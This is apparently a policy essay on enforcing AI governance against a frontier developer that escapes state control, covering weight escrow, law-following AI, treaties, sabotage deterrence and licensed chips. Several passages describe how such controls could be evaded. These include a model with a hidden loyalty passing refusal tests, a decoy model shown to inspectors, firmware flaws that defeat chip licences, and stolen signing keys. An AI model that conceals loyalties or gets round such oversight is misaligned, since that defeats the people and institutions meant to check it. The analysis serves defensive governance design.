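Evaluators would notice at once if a developer shut them out, so they make a breach more likely to be detected, but they don't reduce what the developer gains from it. If the state can't punish the developer, evaluators can only watch. They are most useful earlier, when they can warn officials that a lead is growing, but the warning helps only if officials act on it. Examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years while its staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the regulator later admitted that it had missed chances to act.

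Developers can also weaken the arrangement without ending it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz thinks neither it nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator kept out of one project for a plausible reason may not know what the project involved. A law could limit such exclusions, but someone would have to decide which reasons were genuine.

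A deposit of model weights would directly reduce what the developer gains by breaking the agreement. Some software suppliers already do something similar by leaving their source code with a neutral agent, who hands it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A frontier developer could likewise leave a copy of each model with a public laboratory or a group of foreign institutes, which would release it to officials if the developer defied a court. In the two-stage example, this could cut the value of breaking the agreement from 100 to 50.

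The developer couldn't take back a copy it had already deposited, but it could stop depositing new ones or deposit a weaker model than the one it was using. For a model on sale, the depositary could send the same questions to its copy and to the developer's service and compare the answers. An internal model has no public service, so an embedded evaluator would have to help. The evaluator could calculate a hash of the model running on the company's machines, and the depositary could check that it matches the hash of its own copy. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A developer that controlled the machines might still show the evaluator a decoy.

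Deposits would need frequent renewal, especially if AI progress sped up, and the depositary would need chips to run its copy. Each depositary would also be another place where the weights could be stolen. Theft is a serious enough concern that Anthropic has postponed training a model partly to protect its weights.

### Sharing the keys

Dividing control of the encryption key would reduce the risk of a model being stolen from a depositary. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of splitting a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any fewer reveal nothing. A depositary could store an encrypted model and split the key among five custodians, such as a court, a state government and a university, so that any three together could unlock it.

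If the custodians act independently and each has a 10% chance of giving way to an improper request, the chance that at least three of the five give way is about 0.9%. If each also has a 90% chance of answering a proper request, at least three will answer about 99.1% of the time. But if all five relied on the developer for money or AI, they might behave like one custodian, and the chance of an improper release would be close to 10%.

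The same method could apply to the developer's own copy, so that its managers couldn't start the model without the custodians' help. This would limit what the developer could do even if nobody could fine it. But a model is normally unencrypted in a chip's memory while it runs, so engineers might copy it from there unless the hardware prevented them. The developer could also secretly train a replacement.

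To stop that, outsiders would need some control over the computers. For example, a law could require data centre owners to refuse any very large training run that an independent body had not approved. To get around it, the developer would have to win over a cloud company or build its own data centre, which takes time and is hard to hide. Cloud companies may not enforce the law reliably, since Amazon and Google would profit from any lead that Anthropic gained. Requiring chips to have a regularly renewed licence to run would not depend on the cloud company's good will in the same way.

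Governments can also divide their purchases among several companies, so that ministers can punish one without losing their protection. This check tends to weaken gradually as each department picks the best product and rivals fall behind or go out of business. No single purchase looks alarming, so only an official who could see every department's contracts would notice. A ministry could limit how much of its critical work one supplier does, but the limit would be hardest to keep when one supplier was far better than the rest, since staff would give up the most by using another.

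### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that governments require AI agents to comply with a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. They use "AI agent" to mean a system that can do computer-based work about as well as a human expert. They argue that programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their owner that would break the law whenever they could get away with it.

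Law-following AI comes close to passing the two-stage test. If AI does most of a developer's work and refuses to falsify records for inspectors, managers have to find people to do it. This slows them down and makes it more likely that someone will reveal the falsification. No judge or marshal has to act at that point, so the check could still work when the state is weak.

The people who trained the model could still retrain it, since even outsiders have cheaply stripped safeguards from existing models. A developer might show inspectors a law-abiding version and keep an obedient one for itself. Engineers might notice the retraining, and evaluators could test whether a model refused illegal requests, but a model with a hidden loyalty might pass the test. Law-following AI is therefore a much stronger check if no one person can change the model, which is why Cotra combines it with internal controls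 on the chief executive. Requiring custodians to approve every retraining run would strengthen it further.

The law is also often unclear. After months of argument, two federal courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the government had lawfully excluded Anthropic. An AI agent would often have to judge such questions in seconds. If it refused only plainly illegal orders, as soldiers are taught to do, a clever executive could break a large task into steps that each looked harmless.

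### What early rules could get wrong

Amodei explains in his June essay why he was slow to support binding rules. When Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. But the flexibility that let Anthropic repair its policy also let it remove the pause pledge, so lawmakers can't get all the benefits of both flexible and binding rules.

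Rules based on computing power have become outdated. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, criticizes sample legislation from Anthropic for covering any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU uses the same threshold, but today's frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. A threshold chosen for the strongest models of 2023 would now also cover models much weaker than today's best. Better algorithms could also allow a dangerous model to be trained with too little computing power to reach the threshold.

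The English settlement of 1689 offers a way round some of these problems. It fixed who had to agree to a tax but not the rate, so Parliament could respond to each war and harvest. Lawmakers could similarly settle who may inspect a model, who holds copies and whose consent a large training run requires, and leave the thresholds to an agency. If the agency set them too low or too high, it could correct them without starting again.

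Early rules might also protect the companies that are already ahead. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is about 0.03% of revenue for a company that brings in $60 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $200 million. Hot Air claims that Amodei's plan would put Anthropic's friends in charge of inspecting its competitors, though its evidence is mostly about personal connections. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework guards against this by calling for evaluators without financial ties and a system to stop developers shopping for lenient ones. The concern about competitors still matters a great deal, because if rules drove out smaller developers, the state would have fewer alternatives to the leader and ministers would be less willing to punish it.

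Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. That is too harsh, because Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But the state would have to enforce that procedure against itself. A president who could block any training run could also block the runs of every company but one, creating the monopoly the law was meant to prevent.

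Several enforcers would be harder to misuse than one. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants people harmed by an AI company to keep the right to sue. The Senate draft would instead have overridden state laws, leaving fewer officials able to act. Amodei also suggests giving a court or legal panel an off switch for the government's autonomous weapons. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress to approve the government's most important uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior appointments. The concern is that AI would not restrain a president as soldiers and civil servants do.

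Some critics would avoid most of these difficulties by preventing the advantage altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the ban worked, nobody would have to enforce a bargain against a developer the law could no longer reach. But officials would have to recognise a banned system before anyone finished building it, and keep every company from trying to build one for as long as the ban lasted.

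## Could treaties or controls built into chips take over from courts?

A ban or a speed limit in one country depends on that country's government to enforce it. A developer that had escaped its own government's control could ignore both, but it would probably still need things from abroad, such as chips from Taiwan and customers in Europe. Some people would therefore have a group of states enforce the rules. Others would build part of the enforcement into the chips, which would stop working unless somebody outside the company kept approving their use.

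### Other states as enforcers

A treaty binds states rather than companies, so each member of an AI treaty would promise to keep the developers on its territory within agreed limits and to let the other members check. If a developer broke the limits and its own government did nothing, the other members could press that government. They could also act against the company itself by closing their markets to it, freezing its foreign assets or stopping its supply of chips.

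A developer obeys while the expected penalty, p × q × S, is at least its gain from a breach, G. If a coalition can impose sanctions, its members' expected penalties add up. For example, a developer that is certain to be caught might face a $100 billion penalty from its home government, but the government relies on it so much that there is only a 10% chance of action, so the expected penalty is $10 billion. Four other countries could each impose a $20 billion penalty, and each is 50% likely to act, which adds 4 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $40 billion. A breach worth $30 billion would be profitable if only the home government could act, but not when the expected penalty is $50 billion.

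In this example, the foreign governments have less power over the company than its own government does, but they are more willing to use it because they depend on the company less. They would lose that advantage if the company's AI guarded their electricity grids too.

The condition also applies to the home government. It will restrain its developer if it expects to lose at least as much from the other members' sanctions as it would gain from letting the developer pull ahead. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war may value that gain very highly.

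A useful treaty could start with few members. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power. But these two countries would also gain the most from breaking it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if other countries accepted international control. The offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which argued that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. A uranium plant that serves a power station can look much like one that serves a bomb factory, so an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended. The report proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Anyone else who built such a plant would break the rules, whatever they said it was for.

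Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs, about a dozen at most, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

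The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the irreversible step. Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his bomb project while only the Americans had the bomb. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Acemoglu describes the same difficulty between rulers and citizens, who can't make a bargain when nobody can enforce it.

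The dispute over the veto was also about enforcement. If a violator can veto its own punishment, q is zero for that state and probably for its allies. Without a veto, a state has to trust the other members not to invent a violation.

An AI treaty would probably revive both disputes. A country whose developers were ahead would want to keep its lead until inspections worked, and a country that was behind would suspect a plan to keep it behind. Inspections would be easier in one respect, because frontier models need chips that very few factories can make, much as bombs need uranium or plutonium.

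### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way for states to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate the world or lose control of a dangerous system. Since the major powers all have the means to do this, each should expect its own attempt at dominance to fail. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

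In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account, states would begin with spying and move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, they could openly attack a data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, the building itself. The three want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance and to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

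MAIM could reach a developer that its own government couldn't or wouldn't control, because a foreign state doesn't need the home government's permission to sabotage a data centre. Like a seizure, sabotage can also prevent the breach, however much the developer hoped to gain from it.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not know when to act. Satellites and spies can help them count chips and data centres but could miss an advance in algorithms. A sudden breakthrough might be complete before rivals noticed, and a false alarm might lead them to attack a harmless project. The extra spying needed to avoid such mistakes could itself start a conflict. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work even when states have imperfect information. The Cold War gives them some support, since neither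 side knew exactly what the other had.

Sabotage may also do little more than delay a developer. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer that kept copies of its model's weights in several places could recover from an attack on one site, perhaps quickly. If its AI also defended its networks better than anyone could attack them, a rival state's only remaining option would be missiles. Few governments would bomb a company inside a nuclear power on uncertain evidence.

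### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what today's frontier models use, and monitor runs above 10^22. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to monitoring. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would let people build stronger models under the same cap.

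The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the cap on training. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need less than 12 days. Inspectors would have to find clusters of that size, which use about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a small factory.

A treaty meant only to stop one developer from pulling far ahead could allow much larger training runs and would be easier to police. Reaching 10^27 operations takes 100,000 H100s nearly four months at full speed. A data centre of that size needs well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

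MIRI's draft allows members to answer violations with sanctions and eventually with sabotage or military force. In effect it gives MAIM an agreed trigger, because a state that attacked an illegal data centre could cite a rule that both sides had accepted. The two sides might still disagree about whether anyone had broken it.

### Secret work, protected companies and departing members

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. Western governments had suspected this for years, but they learned much of what they knew about the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. A treaty that relies on defectors to reveal violations would probably be too slow for AI.

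Inspectors might have more success checking AI because it runs on chips they can count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a hash of the weights they are processing. The developer would later give inspectors a log of its training, and they would rerun small parts of it to see whether the hashes from a sample of chips matched. If a secret project used 1% of a developer's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling wouldn't help if the secret project ran on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

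Even a well-run inspectorate needs governments to act on its findings. Gomes wants an international body for AI with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can report that a country has broken its commitments, but they cannot punish it. The agency can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally.

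From 2009 a UN panel of experts reported on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then getting weapons from North Korea, vetoed the panel's renewal. Most of the Security Council wanted the panel to continue, but it had to close because its mandate ended unless the Council renewed it. A government that wanted to shield its own AI company could likewise block the renewal of an inspectorate whose mandate regularly expired. It would be safer to let the inspectorate continue until a majority voted to end it.

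A state can also withdraw from a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond but didn't prevent the test. If AI progress became ten times as fast, the three-month notice period would bring as much progress as 30 months do at today's pace.

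Members might instead stay in the treaty and stop enforcing it. Taiwan would lose sales if it cut off a large buyer of chips, and an ally that closed its market would lose a useful service. Each member would prefer the others to bear these losses. Since a few states control most of the chip supply, a small group could do much of the enforcing, and its members would find it harder to leave the work to one another unnoticed.

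### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have been talking about AI for three years without coming close to such a treaty. Fudan University traces the talks to a meeting of the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round between officials in Geneva the following May. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the presidents agreed to resume the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two countries set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

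The channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous mistake. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines one country's AI agents getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is currently unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. A company's refusal to admit its own country's inspectors would probably not count as an incident.

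American officials also hoped to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models before release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would help if the two governments ever wanted to inspect each other's developers, because they would have to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

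Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). With no inspections and no stated penalty, each side has little reason to keep the promise if it doubts that the other is keeping it.

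Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump believed the United States was ahead.

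Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the race for better AI. He said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way has a strong reason to shield its leading developer from foreign inspectors. The dispute over chips also continues. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that in the same week China threatened countermeasures against the latest American export curbs. Bessent expected Trump and Xi to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

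### How a chip can show where it is

Controls built into chips would need less cooperation between governments than treaties would, because few companies make the chips. The simplest control is a location check, which relies on a secret key and the speed of light.

The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the computer checks the signature and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

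The check can show that a chip is near the trusted computer but not that it is far away, because an owner can always delay the chip's reply. Several trusted computers in different places can narrow down its location. If a chip stops answering, officials learn only that they should send someone to look for it.

Location checks are meant mainly to catch chip smugglers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats them as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The checks would do little about a developer using its chips in a known data centre, but they could help inspectors keep the complete list of chips that Shavit's sampling method requires.

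### Licences that expire

An offline licence goes further, because the chip stops or slows down without one. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that many AI chips already have security features on which designers could build such controls. A licence could work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores an identity number in each chip, along with the public key of the signer. The signer might be a regulator or an international body.
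2. The signer writes a licence that names the chip and states how much use it allows, then signs the licence with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip over a network or from a memory stick. The chip needs no connection to the signer, which is why the licence is "offline".
4. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the owner hasn't already used it.
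5. The chip counts its running time against the allowance. When it reaches the limit without a new licence, it stops or drops to a small fraction of its normal speed.

If the chip counts its running time, it doesn't need a clock that the owner could turn back. A 30-day licence might allow 720 hours of use. The chip must also reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, or the owner could install a version without the licence check.

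Stopping a developer through the courts requires a judge, an agency head and perhaps a cloud provider each to act, and if they hesitate the developer carries on. Licensed chips stop unless someone signs a renewal every month, so they also stop if the signer is frightened, divided or out of office. In the compliance condition, q becomes the chance that the signer withholds a renewal, which takes less courage and organisation than sending marshals into a data centre.

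The signer could easily lose this advantage. An office that renewed millions of licences a month would probably automate renewals, and doing nothing would again help the developer, because somebody would have to step in to block a renewal. To avoid this, the signer could renew a licence only after receiving a fresh report from inspectors. A developer that shut the inspectors out would then run out of licences without anyone having to decide to punish it.

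### What a refused renewal would do

Suppose a developer has a million chips, and 30% of them need a licence that must be renewed every 30 days. The developer turns away its inspectors, and the signer refuses to renew the licences. If the licences expire on different days, about 10,000 chips stop each day. After 30 days, all 300,000 licensed chips have stopped, but the other 700,000 keep running.

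A project that would have taken 100 days on the full million chips now takes about 143, assuming the work divides evenly. The developer could still run almost 11,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. Many companies would accept this delay to keep inspectors away from their best model. If 90% of the chips needed licences, only 100,000 would be left, and the same project would take 1,000 days.

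The governed share would rise if every new chip needed a licence. If the developer's stock of chips doubled each year, the 700,000 old chips would make up 35% of the total after one year, 17.5% after two and less than 9% after three. Their share of the computing power would be even smaller, because newer chips are faster. Governments that wanted licences to work in 2030 would therefore have to require them well before then. But the developer could anticipate the rule and buy as many unlicensed chips as possible before it took effect.

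The length of the licence matters too. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a developer whose 30-day licence had just been renewed for the last time could make ten months' worth of progress before it expired. A one-day licence would stop the developer sooner, but a single day's fault at the signer's office could then shut down every hospital and bank that used the same chips.

### Old chips, other suppliers and tampering

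Manufacturers might be able to add licences to some existing chips through a firmware update. An owner that planned to break the rules would have no reason to install it, so the control would mainly affect companies already willing to obey.

A rule for Nvidia alone would also miss a lot of computing power. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both. TSMC makes chips for all three designers, so a rule applied at its factories would cover more chips than a rule for one designer. It wouldn't cover Huawei, whose chips come mostly from Chinese factories. Buyers who distrusted the signer would have a reason to switch to Huawei even if its chips were slower.

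China has already shown such distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued publicly against building "kill switches" into them. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the more powerful H200s as they tried to build their own chips, though he thought the companies were many years behind. Rival countries have more reason to make their own chips when foreign governments can do more with a chip after it is sold.

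An owner can also tamper with the controls. Breaking into chips one by one is slow and needs specialist skills, which may be protection enough when the owner has hundreds of thousands of them. A flaw in the firmware is more dangerous because every chip of that type might share it, and a developer with an AI as good at finding software flaws as GPT-6 Cyber would be unusually well equipped to find one. The manufacturer could repair the flaw once somebody reported it, and the signer could refuse the next licence to anyone who didn't install the repair. Inspectors could also look for signs of physical tampering.

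### Who holds the signing key?

Whoever signs the licences is an enforcer too, and a developer could gain an advantage over them as it could over a court. The signer might depend on the developer's AI, or its staff might hope for jobs at the company. If the developer stole the signing key, it could issue its own licences for as long as the chips accepted that key.

A government could misuse the key as well. In February 2026 federal agencies cut off Anthropic within hours of a social media post, and a judge did not block the government's measures until about four weeks later. With a signing key, the president could have stopped the company's computers as well as its federal contracts. Lawmakers in Europe who complained of an American "kill switch" when Anthropic's models became unavailable in June would have even more reason to worry if Washington could stop the chips in European data centres.

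Shared signing reduces both dangers. The manufacturer could design chips to accept a licence only if several independent bodies have signed it. The table assumes that each body has a 10% chance of wrongly signing for a developer that has broken the rules and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing one that has obeyed them.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a rule-breaker gets its renewal | Chance that a developer that obeys loses its renewal |
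|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a rule-breaker to stay in business, but easier for a few signers to shut down a company that has done nothing wrong. Both risks recur with every monthly renewal. If mistakes are independent from month to month, a developer that always obeys has about a 10% chance of losing at least one renewal in a year when three signatures are needed, and about a 64% chance when four are needed. The signers would need a quick way to correct mistakes, but a developer under suspicion would try to use it too.

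These chances hold only if the five bodies judge independently, as with the custodians of a deposited model, and agencies that answered to the same president might not. Choosing signers from different countries would help, but it would revive the dispute over Baruch's veto. If any three of the five could block a licence, three foreign governments could shut down an American developer, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. If the American government could block a licence alone, other countries would be buying chips that it could switch off.

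Even with perfect shared signing of licences, a manufacturer that can issue new firmware can remove the licence check, so firmware updates would need shared signatures too.

### What exists in December 2026

No country is known to require AI chips to have a renewable licence from an outside body. Some commercial products use similar methods. Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several virtual computers slows down if it can't obtain a licence, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Their makers designed these systems to collect fees from ordinary businesses, not to withstand a company determined to break them. More ambitious designs are still at the research stage. Gomes discusses one called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), in which secure hardware would check whether a chip's owner was following agreed rules and could limit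 the computing power available for work that the owner couldn't show was permitted.

Location checks are closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would make chipmakers track exported AI chips and notify the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

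Companies might not have to use the electronic check, because the draft would also accept inspections of the buyer's premises or statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal experience, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections. Companies that knew when inspectors were coming could move smuggled chips elsewhere first. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require the controls, which Rehman thinks is too long.

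The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment on his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company later announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own location tracking. This suggests Foster was right about the technology, at least for providers that cooperate.

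Two other chip bills are in the same defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. All three bills are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, and it requires ways to detect smuggling but no way to switch chips off. Even if it passes, it would not let anyone stop a developer's chips in Texas or California by refusing to sign a licence.
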